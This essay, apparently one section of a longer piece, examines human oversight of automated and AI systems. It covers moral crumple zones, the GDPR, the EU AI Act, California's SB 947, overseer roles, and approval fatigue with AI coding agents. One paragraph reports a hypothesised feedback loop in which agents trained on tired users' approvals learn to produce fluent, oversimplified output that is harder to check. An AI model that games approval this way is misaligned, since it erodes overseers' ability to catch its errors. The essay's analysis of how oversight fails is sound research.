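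In *When AI builds itself*, published in June, Anthropic said that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise that work. Anthropic used its own models, the systems it was measuring, to rate who was leading.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, also from September, reports that the company had what it calls an automated research intern, a system that works under human direction on well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities. People also had to intervene in over half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, according to Help Net Security.

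A researcher who rescues an agent halfway through a task is a necessary part of that task. When she decides which question the agent should work on next, or stops a line of research, she is directing it from outside. The published share of work that an AI system leads does not distinguish between these roles. It could rise to the same percentage because agents need fewer rescues, in which case people lose a role as components, or because people no longer choose the questions or examine the answers, in which case they lose a role as overseers.

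### Where the two jobs fit the argument

The stages of both jobs can be compared by what happens without the person and what she can do about a mistake.

| Stage | What happens if she does nothing | What she can do about a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driver | The car does not drive | Steer or brake |
| Driver with an assistance system | The car drives on | Take over, if she notices in time |
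| Uber's test operator | The car drove on, but did not always brake hard in an emergency | Take over, if she noticed in time |
| Remote assistant | The car resolves the question, waits or pulls over | Give the right answer, if the car asks |
| Programmer writing code | No code appears | Rewrite it |
| Programmer approving each step | The agent waits | Refuse the step |
| Programmer watching an agent | The agent carries on | Interrupt it |
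| Engineer judging by tests | The agents finish, and release depends on the company's rules | Reject the result, if a test reveals the fault |

Neither driving nor software development shows the steady movement from overseer to component that the first premise predicts. In both jobs, people began as components with complete authority. Drivers became supervisors with the first major advance in automation, while programmers became supervisors after a stage in which they approved every step. Driving fits the premise best at its latest stage, in which a remote assistant answers the software's requests and sees nothing between them.

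She is also the clearest counterexample to the second premise. Waymo asks her about school buses and traffic lights because its software sometimes cannot interpret them with enough confidence. She has an ability that the software lacks, but she uses it only to answer the questions she is sent. She cannot look at the other cars or decide when they should request help.

An engineer who judges code by its tests may never see most of it, so she is further from the work than a remote assistant is from the road. She probably still has more control, because she chose the goal and can discard the whole result before anyone uses it. Software can usually be held back after it is written, but a car in traffic acts immediately, so only the people who decide whether to allow it on the road can reject its driving as a whole.

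## Who is responsible, and what the law requires of the person

After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, prosecutors charged the woman in the driver's seat and not the company that had designed her job. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the crash as an example of how blame can fall on the nearest human operator. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. Elish argues that the operator of an automated system may become "simply a component" that absorbs the moral and legal blame, protecting the technology.

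An organisation can therefore treat the same person as a component when it designs a system and as an overseer after the system fails.

### Two accidents

Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the water supply that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down automatically and backup systems started, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators were misled by the readings they did have into thinking there was too much water, so they switched off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

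The presidential commission that investigated the accident found systemic problems at the plant, and one of its main recommendations was to pay more attention to how people interact with the controls. But the commission also wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident without human failures. The *Los Angeles Times* had already run a front-page headline blaming human error. Managers had known about trouble with the pipe for weeks and had kept the reactor running.

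Her second case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected, and the flight computer stopped preventing the pilots from stalling the aircraft. One pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The aircraft's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and silenced the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned.

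French investigators listed the crew's training and the feedback the aircraft gave them among the causes, but American news outlets led with the pilots' confusion. Airbus knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this aircraft.

Certification rules can also direct blame towards the operator. Under the US standards that Elish describes, an autopilot has worked correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. No certificate covers how the autopilot and crew work together, so if the autopilot gives an unprepared crew that much time in a difficult situation and they crash, only the crew can have failed.

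### Testing the argument

Elish does not set out her argument as a series of premises, but it amounts to this:

1. People deserve blame for a harm only to the extent that they could control what caused it.
2. A person who has become a component of an automated system has little control over it.
3. She therefore deserves little of the blame when the system fails.
4. In practice, people put much of the blame on her.
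5. They therefore blame the wrong person, or at least blame her too much.

The first premise is plausible for moral blame if control includes earlier choices. A driver who falls asleep has no control when he crashes, but he may have chosen to set off tired. The managers at Three Mile Island were not operating the controls that night, but they had decided to keep running a plant with a faulty pipe. The premise is less reliable for legal liability, since an employer may have to pay for an employee's mistake that it could not have prevented. Elish writes about how the public assigns blame, mainly in the United States, and does not address liability.

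The second premise is too broad. The operators at Three Mile Island had enough control to switch off the emergency pumps, and they made the accident worse by doing so. They lacked accurate information. The Air France pilots had more direct control of the aircraft after the autopilot disconnected than before. A person can be a working part of a system and still have great power over it, so the premise holds only for people who lack the information, time or skill to use their power well. Elish recognises these differences between her cases, although her general definition refers only to "limited control".

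Her evidence for the fourth step is a few accidents and their press coverage, which can show that the pattern exists but not how common it is. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. If a technician quickly entered a certain incorrect series of commands, the machine delivered a dose but indicated that it had not, so the technician gave another. The press blamed the computer, and patients sued the manufacturer.

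Elish points out that the Therac-25 accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians' only sign that anything was wrong was patients' reports of pain. After the two 737 MAX crashes, US investigators criticised Boeing's assumptions about pilots rather than the pilots. Operators are probably most exposed to blame when an accident is sudden and public and they seem, in hindsight, to have had a chance to prevent it.

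### When the operator accepted the duty

A defender of the usual practice could reply that the operator freely agreed to watch the machine and was paid for it, so she shares the responsibility if she fails to watch. Similarly, under US aviation law, the pilot in command is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to, the operation" of the aircraft, and courts have consistently upheld the rule.

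The rule is fair in that it gives the pilot authority along with responsibility. Elish objects that it has stayed the same for decades while much of the actual control has passed to computers and their designers.

Accepting a duty makes a person responsible for what she could reasonably have done. The Uber operator had agreed to watch the road but spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, so she is partly responsible. But nobody can take on a duty to do the impossible, even if an employer writes it into a contract.

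Suppose a reviewer checks 200 automated decisions a day, 1% of them are wrong, and even with full attention she misses one wrong decision in ten. Two wrong decisions reach her each day, and she misses one every five days, or about 46 in a working year of 230 days. Even if one of those errors ruins somebody's life, missing it is not evidence that she was careless, because a careful reviewer would have missed as many. She is at fault only if she did worse than a careful person would have in the same conditions. The employer is responsible for running the process, because it could have calculated before hiring her that about 46 errors a year would get through.

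Holding an operator responsible also does not reduce anyone else's responsibility. An operator can be to blame for looking away, and her employer can be to blame for giving her a job in which people predictably do so. The crumple zone is most harmful when investigators blame only the operator and leave the design unchanged.

### Decisions made solely by a machine

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions, such as when the person consents or a contract makes the processing necessary.

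The word "solely" makes the protection depend on whether a human took part, so a company could try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "approve" on each decision. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes how regulators have tried to prevent this. The UK's data protection regulator has advised that a decision is still covered if a person has merely "rubber-stamped" it. A working party of European regulators wanted human involvement to be meaningful and carried out by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

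Both bodies also warned that a decision may count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the software too often. This is a poor test, because a high agreement rate does not show whether reviewers are judging the outputs. The same is true of the 93% approval rate among Claude Code's users.

#### The SCHUFA ruling

SCHUFA is a German agency that scores loan applicants for banks. In a case about its scoring, the Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide how Article 22 applies when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. According to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, a consumer who was refused credit because of his score asked SCHUFA to explain the logic behind the score and to erase his data. The dispute reached the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the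 score was itself an automated decision.

SCHUFA argued that it made no decision, since any harm to the applicant came from the bank's independent choice. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It held that calculating a score is an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person.

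Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes two parts of the ruling's reasoning. First, an insufficient score led banks to refuse the applicant "in almost all cases". Second, the law would have a gap if only the bank's act counted as a decision and the score counted as mere preparation. Companies could then get around Article 22 by dividing the work between them, and the applicant would have no claim under that article against SCHUFA, even though SCHUFA had produced the score the bank relied on.

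The bank is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, because no applicant gets a loan until the bank grants it. The Court nevertheless treated the score as the decision, because the bank had so little influence on the result. A company therefore cannot rely on a person's place in the causal chain to show that a human decided. The ruling also counters the moral crumple zone by placing legal duties on the company that built the score, not only on the people who received it.

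The Court gave no figure for how heavily a company must rely on a score before the score itself counts as a decision. Suppose one bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores, and another refuses 60 after looking at their income and savings. The same SCHUFA score is almost certainly a decision at the first bank and perhaps not at the second. SCHUFA's legal position therefore depends on how its customers use the score, which it may not know. The applicant had not yet won, because the Court sent the case back to the court in Wiesbaden to determine whether German law allowed an exemption, as the law firm Michalsons explains.

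### Systems that people can oversee

The EU's AI Act takes a different approach. Article 14, as the EU adopted it in 2024, requires the providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people who do this must be in a position to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias;
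- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override its output;
- stop it safely.

Under Article 14, it is enough for a person to watch the system and be able to stop it. No one has to approve each output, except in certain systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, where two people must confirm a match. The article's wording is therefore close to Baum and Laux's definition of an overseer, while Article 22 of the GDPR is mainly about whether a human was in the loop.

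The two laws also focus on different parties. Article 22 gives a right to the person affected by the decision. Article 14 places a design duty on the provider, and a separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose competent, trained people to oversee it. In 2026 the EU relaxed the Act's general duty to ensure that staff understand AI, so organisations now need only take measures to support their learning. But the specific duties about the people who oversee high-risk systems remain, according to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026).

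Article 14 covers what people are able to do, which may differ from what they actually do. A provider could supply clear displays, a warning about automation bias and a stop button, and the overseer might still miss most of the system's errors. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the machine's output, so awareness of the bias is probably a weak remedy. He also found that none of the policies he reviewed, including the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, required testing how well people and an algorithm work together before the algorithm is put into use.

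#### When the duties begin

Article 14 does not apply yet. The 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before the duties for high-risk systems would have begun. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Examples | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Systems for uses listed in Annex III of the Act | Recruitment and staff management, credit checks, education, law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
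| Systems that are products, or safety components of products, under EU laws listed in Annex I | Medical devices, toys, lifts | 2 August 2028 |

These dates are fixed. They do not depend on whether standards bodies have finished the technical standards that companies are waiting for.

A system already on the market before the date that applies to it comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, although a separate rule covers systems intended for public authorities. A private employer could therefore buy recruitment software in November 2027 and use it for years without the provider having to meet Article 14, as long as nobody significantly redesigns it.

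### A person in every firing decision

California has recently passed a law that requires a person's involvement in a specific kind of decision. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the text. It has two main rules for employers who discipline or fire people with the help of software that produces scores, classifications or recommendations:

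- An employer may not rely solely on the software.
- An employer who relies primarily on the software must direct a human to corroborate the decision.

The employer may not use the output for the decision if the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, or if the employer cannot corroborate it. The employer must also tell the worker in writing that it relied primarily on software and that a human reviewed the decision. The worker can ask for a description of the personal data the software used.

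Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, said in a California Senate press release that it aimed to keep AI "a tool controlled by humans". The law gives the human reviewer a narrower role than this suggests. When an employer relies primarily on software to decide on a dismissal, it cannot lawfully dismiss anyone until a person has corroborated the output. If the reviewer finds the output misleading, the employer cannot use it. But the reviewer checks only one decision at a time. The law does not require anyone to monitor the software across many decisions, and it does not give the reviewer the power to switch it off.

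The word "corroborate" also directs her to look for support for a conclusion that the software has already reached, and she may use the same data that the software used. Suppose a warehouse fires people whose scanners record too few parcels, and one worker's scanner misses every third parcel. The software gives him a low score. The reviewer opens the scanner's records, finds the same low count and corroborates the decision, because her check relies on the same faulty scanner.

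An earlier version of the bill would have prevented some of this. It would have required a reviewer to conduct "an independent investigation" whenever an employer used software even to assist with such a decision, according to a California Legislature analysis. The final law allows the reviewer to consult managers' evaluations, examples of the employee's work and interviews with witnesses, but does not require it.

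Employers may also dispute whether they need a reviewer. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) points out that the law does not define "primarily relies". An employer who can show that software was only one factor among several does not need anyone to corroborate the software's output. But once the state's Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor has shown that the employer used such software to discipline or fire someone, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the software or that it followed the rules. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, which is small next to a year's wages, though prosecutors can also seek punitive damages.

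The reviewer's employer will largely determine whether she exercises judgment. The law forbids retaliation against employees who use their rights under it, but it does not expressly protect a reviewer who keeps refusing to corroborate. It also does not set a minimum time for each review or require any training.

The three laws create different roles:

| Law | When it applies | What the person has to do | Her place in the process |
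|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A significant decision about someone would otherwise be solely automated | Take a meaningful part in the decision | Gate |
| AI Act, Article 14 | A high-risk AI system is in use | Be able to understand, override and stop the system | Usually a switch |
| California's SB 947 | An employer relies primarily on software to discipline or fire someone | Corroborate the software's output | Gate, with a veto over that output |

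### What human oversight policies assume

Green surveyed 41 documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of the algorithms governments use. They comprise 23 passed or proposed laws, 8 pieces of official guidance and 10 documents about controversial American tools that estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend or that a child will suffer neglect. He found three approaches:

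- Twenty restrict decisions that are solely automated, as the GDPR does.
- Fourteen emphasise that a human being keeps the discretion to depart from the algorithm's advice.
- Seven require human involvement to be "meaningful", but none defines the term precisely.

He found these documents by searching for recent laws, news and research, so the numbers do not show how common each approach is worldwide. They are more useful for showing what policymakers have in mind.

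Green first concludes that the policies lack evidence, because most research suggests that people cannot do what the policies expect of them. Police in London who used live facial recognition believed its matches about three times as often as the matches were correct. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode advice to release defendants, and were often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same risk score. Explaining how an algorithm reached its answer did not reliably help people use it, and sometimes made them trust wrong answers more. But Green mentions one study in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, corrected many of an algorithm's errors.

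Second, Green concludes that the policies do harm by making bad algorithms seem safe. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score has no purpose if it can never change a sentence, and that if it does change sentences, the court's concerns about errors and bias remain despite the judge's discretion.

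Oversight policies can also move blame from the people who choose an algorithm to the people who use it. Police in Detroit arrested a Black man after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the software blamed the investigators. So did the police chief, who called their work sloppy even though he had said the software was wrong 96% of the time. The detective and the commanding officer faced discipline.

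Simple arithmetic supports Green's view that better checking would not have been enough. Of every 100 matches, 96 would be wrong and 4 right. If investigators recognised nine out of ten wrong matches, an impressive rate, and never rejected a right one, they would still pursue about 10 wrong matches and 4 right ones, so roughly 70% of the people they pursued would be innocent. The investigators deserve criticism for not doing more, as Green accepts, but the chief and the companies had given them a task at which even careful people would often fail.

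#### Oversight by institutions

Green wants governments to stop relying on a person at the end of the process and to decide more carefully whether to use an algorithm at all. Under his proposal, an agency would first have to justify the algorithm in writing. Some uses, such as police facial recognition, would be forbidden however accurate the software was. For the rest, the agency would consider how much the decision depends on human discretion and how far it can trust the algorithm.

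| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | Mainly or only people decide, with the algorithm's help if research shows a benefit |
| **Untrustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only people decide, with the algorithm's help if research shows a benefit | Only people decide |

If the agency wants people to oversee the algorithm, it would have to show that they can do so. Developers would test this in experiments, first with members of the public and then with the officials who would use the algorithm, and the agency would keep monitoring the results after adopting it. In the second stage, the public or an elected body would review the agency's report and could reject the algorithm. Green models this review on the one in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's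 approval before they use surveillance technology.

The demand for evidence is the strongest part of the proposal, since it would require measuring what is now assumed about people. The second stage is less certain to work, because a busy council could rubber-stamp long technical reports without understanding them.

Green's evidence also covers only part of what other writers mean by oversight. He uses the term for human judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision. Most of the studies he cites are therefore about people receiving advice on individual cases. They do not show that people are bad at reviewing a system's record over a year and withdrawing the system if necessary, and his own proposal depends on people doing that well.

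### The MABA-MABA trap

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, trace the same problem to the old habit of listing what people and machines each do better. A lawmaker who worries that an algorithm is inflexible or makes strange mistakes may add a person for flexibility and common sense, and expect the combination to have the strengths of both. The paper calls this the MABA-MABA trap, after the acronym associated with the Fitts list. It is a trap because a person and a machine working together have problems that neither has alone, such as automation bias, in which the person defers to the machine.

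The three law professors do not argue for or against having a person in any particular decision. They want lawmakers to regulate the whole system of person and machine, as regulators already do for railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices, and to make clear what the person is there to do. They distinguish nine kinds of role:

| Role | What the person is there to do |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch errors and bias, or adapt a decision to unusual circumstances |
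| Resilience | Keep the system safe, or stop it, when something goes wrong |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for a decision, so that people can accept it as legitimate |
| Dignitary | Respect the dignity of the people whom the decision affects |
| Accountability | Take legal or moral responsibility |
| Stand-in | Represent human values, or show that someone has responded to a concern |
| Friction | Slow the process down |
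| "Warm body" | Keep a human job in existence |
| Interface | Help other people deal with the system |

Only the corrective and resilience roles clearly require a person who can change what the system does. Someone can keep a job, slow a process or explain the software to customers without any power over it. Any of these people would satisfy a law that requires only "a human in the loop", and so would someone who is there only to take the blame. A job that makes a person accountable without the power to correct anything formally creates what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

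The roles can also conflict. A reviewer whose purpose is to slow down hasty firings succeeds if she takes a week over each case, but an employer who thinks she is there to catch errors may measure her by how many cases she finishes in a day. California's law appears to give its reviewer a corrective role and perhaps a dignitary one as well, since the worker learns that a person reviewed the decision. The law states neither purpose, so a court deciding whether a brief review was good enough will have little guidance.

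### Reasons to want a human decision-maker anyway

Much of the evidence against human oversight concerns accuracy, and some people think accuracy is the wrong measure. Even if software and a manager made the same number of mistakes about whom to fire, many workers would still rather have the manager decide. She could listen to an explanation that no programmer foresaw, and she would have to face the person she was firing.

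Green himself sets out part of this case, citing research in which people considered decisions by algorithms less trustworthy and less fair than human ones, and found it dehumanising to have an algorithm evaluate them. He also cites Reuben Binns's argument that treating people justly as individuals requires human judgment when a decision involves ethics and context. An algorithm applies rules fixed in advance, so it cannot decide that a rule should not apply to a particular person.

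The argument from accountability is that somebody must answer for a decision, and a machine cannot. Elish agrees that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, because society cannot hold machines to account in a way that serves justice. Her complaint is about which people have to answer.

Accountability is only a weak reason to have a person review every decision. The head of the agency that adopted the software can answer for its results without seeing each case, and has far more control over the software than a clerk who reviews its decisions has. A law could meet the demand for accountability by naming that official as the person responsible.

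The argument from dignity better supports involving a person in each case, because it concerns how someone treats the individual. But it doesn't justify a reviewer who merely approves what the software recommends. A worker who pleads with a manager who can't change the result has had only the appearance of a hearing, and might reasonably feel more insulted than if a letter had told him that a computer decided. The reviewer must have time to listen and be free to reach a different decision.

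Protecting dignity by having a human decide can also make decisions less accurate. The hypothetical reviewer who lowered a machine's accuracy from 99% to 94.55% caused 445 additional wrong decisions in 10,000 cases. If those cases were claims for disability benefits, hundreds more people would get the wrong decision so that all 10,000 could have a human decision-maker, and some of the claimants would probably prefer to have the machine decide.

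A government could spend less on hearings by letting software grant claims and having people decide every refusal, as New Zealand's accident insurer planned to do, since people whose claims are granted have little need of a hearing. It would be cheaper still to let the software refuse claims too and give people a right to human review afterwards, as at least 12 of the laws in Green's survey do. Green objects that people must then ask for help after a decision has already harmed them, and many will not know that they can or will lack the means to do so. Holding a hearing before a refusal takes effect spares them from having to ask, but the agency must then pay for a hearing for every refusal.

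## What a person needs in order to oversee an automated system

Green wants government agencies to prove that people can oversee an algorithm before relying on them to do it. An agency that agreed would first have to decide what such a person needs. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose four conditions. They treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight, and hold that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she has:

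- causal power, meaning that she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects;
- epistemic access, meaning that she knows enough about the situation, including what would reduce the risk;
- self-control, meaning that she can choose any course of action open to her and carry it out;
- fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to reduce the risk and gives other people's interests due weight.

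How much power or knowledge an overseer needs depends on the setting. Someone who works beside a factory robot might need a stop button. A member of a university admissions committee might only need to be free to disregard the software's ranking and report problems to the supplier.

### Four reviewers who approve everything

In an invented benefits office, four reviewers approve every decision that the software proposes, and each lacks a different condition.

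The first reviewer has no causal power. She can click "reject", but the payments department follows the software's decision anyway. Sterz and colleagues call this a pseudo-option and give the example of a stop button that doesn't work. Once she realises her clicks change nothing, she has no reason to read the claims.

The second reviewer's rejections take effect, but she sees only a score and a claimant number, so she has no grounds for rejecting anything. Showing her the whole file might not be enough, since some risks are apparent only to someone with the right legal, social or cultural knowledge.

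The third overseer has the file and knows the rules, but she is at the end of a long shift in which almost every claim has been fine, and she no longer takes in what she reads. Sterz and colleagues would say she lacks self-control, which need not be a personal failing. They describe a job overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles that is so uneventful any normal person's mind would wander.

The fourth overseer is alert and could catch errors, but she has to write a report every time she rejects a decision but not when she approves one. Sterz and colleagues think that having to justify their conduct can make overseers more attentive, but can also discourage them from overriding the system. Conflicting duties can also discourage overrides. A personnel manager who has to invite the strongest candidates may be reluctant to correct unfair hiring software if that means inviting people who look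 weaker on paper.

Their manager sees that all four reviewers have a 100% approval rate but cannot tell what is wrong. Training might help the second reviewer but would not help the first. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and research into work design, suggests that a motivating and satisfying job makes appropriate intentions more likely. Such a job could help the third and fourth reviewers, though less paperwork would probably help the fourth more.

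Sterz and colleagues also hold that anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for reducing the risk. On this account, whether the operator in the Uber crash in Tempe was responsible depends on which condition she lacked. If the test loop was too monotonous for a normal person to keep watching the road, she lacked self-control and was not responsible. If she could have watched but preferred her television show, she lacked fitting intentions and was responsible. The evidence partly supports both explanations.

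The definition is close to circular, because the clearest sign that someone knows enough to catch errors is that she catches them. The four conditions are therefore most useful for working out why oversight has failed, while a company has to measure oversight to find out whether it works.

### Oversight in layers

The four conditions describe one person, but a hospital or a bank usually spreads oversight across several people. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides such an organisation into a task layer, where people and software do the work, and an oversight layer, where people watch and correct it.

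One example is software that looks for bleeding in head scans. In the task layer, the software marks suspicious areas, and a radiologist reads the scan and makes the diagnosis. In the oversight layer, a senior radiologist audits diagnoses, and a clinical safety officer watches for changes in the software's performance.

Monitoring and intervention connect the layers. Overseers monitor by collecting information about the work and judging the risk. They intervene by acting to reduce that risk, then watching what happens. Monitoring fails if the right information is unavailable, or if the overseer misses or misreads it. Intervention fails if the overseer lacks the authority, skill or willingness to act, or if no workable action exists. For example, a senior radiologist may have the authority to switch the software off at midnight, but doing so isn't workable if nobody else can read the night's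 scans.

Gaube and colleagues model this process as a control loop, in which people keep adjusting their actions based on the results. Craik studied wartime operators in much the same way. An engineer can therefore represent an overseer as part of a larger loop, while the overseer still oversees the loop inside it.

The two layers contain roles rather than individuals, so one person can be in both. The radiologist who reads the scans is part of the task, because the hospital needs her diagnosis. She also oversees the software when she corrects its output. This is the role duality that Baum and Laux describe, and they worried that a person in this position loses critical distance. Gaube and colleagues deal with the problem by dividing the oversight layer into at least three:

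- In real-time oversight, someone corrects single outputs before they do harm, as when the radiologist changes the report on one patient.
- In systemic oversight, someone follows the results of many cases and can have the software retrained or redesigned.
- In compliance oversight, someone enforces rules and contracts, for example a hospital officer who uses patients' reports to order retraining.

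People in the further layers can compare results across patients. Suppose the software begins to miss one more bleed in every 200 than it did last year. No single scan would reveal the change, but a safety officer who compares the two years might find it. She also has no patients waiting for her signature, so she has less reason to keep the process moving.

The layers of oversight can still miss the same errors. If the safety officer judges the software by how often radiologists correct it, a tired radiologist who approves everything will make the software look perfect. The officer needs evidence that does not depend on the radiologist, such as what surgeons later find when they operate.

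Gaube and colleagues turned their framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two official overseers might each leave the work to the other. The template is evidently good for finding such gaps on paper, but these exercises do not test whether using it makes anyone safer.

### Whether overseeing erodes the ability to oversee

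A company could meet all four conditions on an overseer's first day and no longer meet them a year later. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, summarise the problem as "oversight degrades the overseer". They say that users of AI agents develop approval fatigue. Because the agent does the underlying work, users also get less practice at that work and become worse at judging it.

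Mitchell and colleagues add that developers could unintentionally make this worse. Many developers use people's approvals as a sign that an agent did well, and may train the next version on them. If tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, this training will teach agents to produce confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which are harder to check properly. Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential feedback loop and do not report a case of it.

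Their slogan claims more than their evidence supports, since most of that evidence is about people who use AI to do their work, such as students who write essays with it. A user who accepts an agent's output and a user who checks it closely for faults are both overseeing it, but only the first has clearly stopped practising the skills involved. The colonoscopy studies also had mixed results on whether skill declines at all. A safer claim is that passive use of AI may erode the abilities that oversight needs.

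An experiment with a coding agent shows how weak oversight can be even over a single session. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete six short programming tasks each. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a fault that made the automatic checks fail, and in the remaining two it had a silent fault that the checks did not detect. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

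Participants usually spotted the faults that made the checks fail, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 silent faults with results. They rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases they missed.

Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used AI agents did no better or worse than the rest. This is slight evidence against the idea that regular use makes people worse at catching faults, but a one-session experiment cannot show a decline over months.

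### Three remedies

Mitchell and colleagues list more than 20 remedies, from enforced breaks to separating the overseer from anyone who benefits from an approval. Three of them address the problem most directly.

#### Requiring reasons before approval

A company can make a reviewer record her own view before she sees the machine's output, or make her answer a question such as what evidence would change her mind. Earlier experiments with AI advice partly support this. Sterz and colleagues report that making people think about a case for a while before they decide seems to partly counter the influence of the machine's answer, but that people accept systems that require this less readily.

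Requiring reasons also takes time. If an agent sends 60 requests an hour and each answer takes 20 seconds, the user spends a third of her day writing reasons. She would probably soon start pasting in the same sentence. It makes more sense to require reasons only for steps that are costly or hard to undo. Among the tests Mitchell and colleagues cite, the closest to an AI agent compared such prompts on an AI's plans for a writing task, but they do not give the results.

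#### Automated pre-checks

Software can check whatever needs no judgment, such as whether a program runs or a payment is under its limit, and leave the rest to a person. Once someone has written the checks, each case takes little work. But there is little evidence for this approach, and the only source Mitchell and colleagues give for it is a website with no named author.

The coding experiment did include such checks, with mixed results. Failed checks got people's attention, but most silent faults survived after the code had passed. It is reasonable to suspect that a pass made people careless, but the experiment cannot show this because it had no group without checks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that some developers who work with agents treat test results as a guarantee that the code is correct. An interface could reduce this danger by listing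 what the checks did not cover.

#### Practice without AI

Mitchell and colleagues want overseers to do the underlying task regularly without AI. Bainbridge's account of how operators lose their skills and the better performance of skilled programmers in the coding experiment both give good reason to expect this to help, but neither shows how much practice is enough. Practising one day a fortnight would take a tenth of an overseer's working time, and she would presumably get less done on those days. Mitchell and colleagues do not report testing this remedy with AI agents.

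### A test with planted errors

A company can test whether any of these remedies works by planting known errors among the cases a person reviews and counting how many she catches. Airports do this with baggage screeners by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

In a hypothetical test, an insurer plants 50 errors among 5,000 cases. The reviewer flags 119 cases, of which 20 are planted errors. Experts then examine the other 99 and conclude that the machine was wrong in 30 and right in 69.

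| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| The machine's own errors | 30 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Correct outputs | 69 | Unknown | Unknown |
| All cases | 119 | 4,881 | 5,000 |

She caught 40% of the planted errors, whereas someone who flagged 119 cases at random would catch about one, so she is not rubber-stamping. But the insurer cannot assume a miss rate of 10% in its safety calculations, because at that rate she would have caught about 45.

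With only 50 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for her catch rate runs from about 28% to 54%, so if she catches 25 next month, the insurer should not conclude that she has improved.

The test also gives a rough estimate of how many real errors got through. If she catches the machine's own errors at the same 40% rate, the 30 she found are 40% of about 75, so she missed about 45. This estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. In the coding experiment, the share of silent faults that people fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so an insurer could make the catch rate look high or low by choosing which errors to plant.

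The reviewer's false alarms matter as much as the errors she catches. If the machine's answer changes whenever she flags a case, she corrects 30 errors but makes 69 right answers wrong. Her review then lowers accuracy, and is worthwhile only if one of the machine's errors does more than 2.3 times as much harm as one of hers. If a second person checks every flagged case, the 69 false alarms mostly take up that person's time.

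If the reviewer catches 20 of the 50 errors in the test, the insurer still won't know why she missed the other 30. It could give the same errors to a fresh expert with plenty of time. If he catches 22, the files probably don't contain enough information for anyone to do much better. If he catches 48, the reviewer may lack time, rest, training or motivation. The test also raises the error rate from about 1.5% of cases to 2.5%, so she may be less alert on an ordinary day, when errors are rarer.

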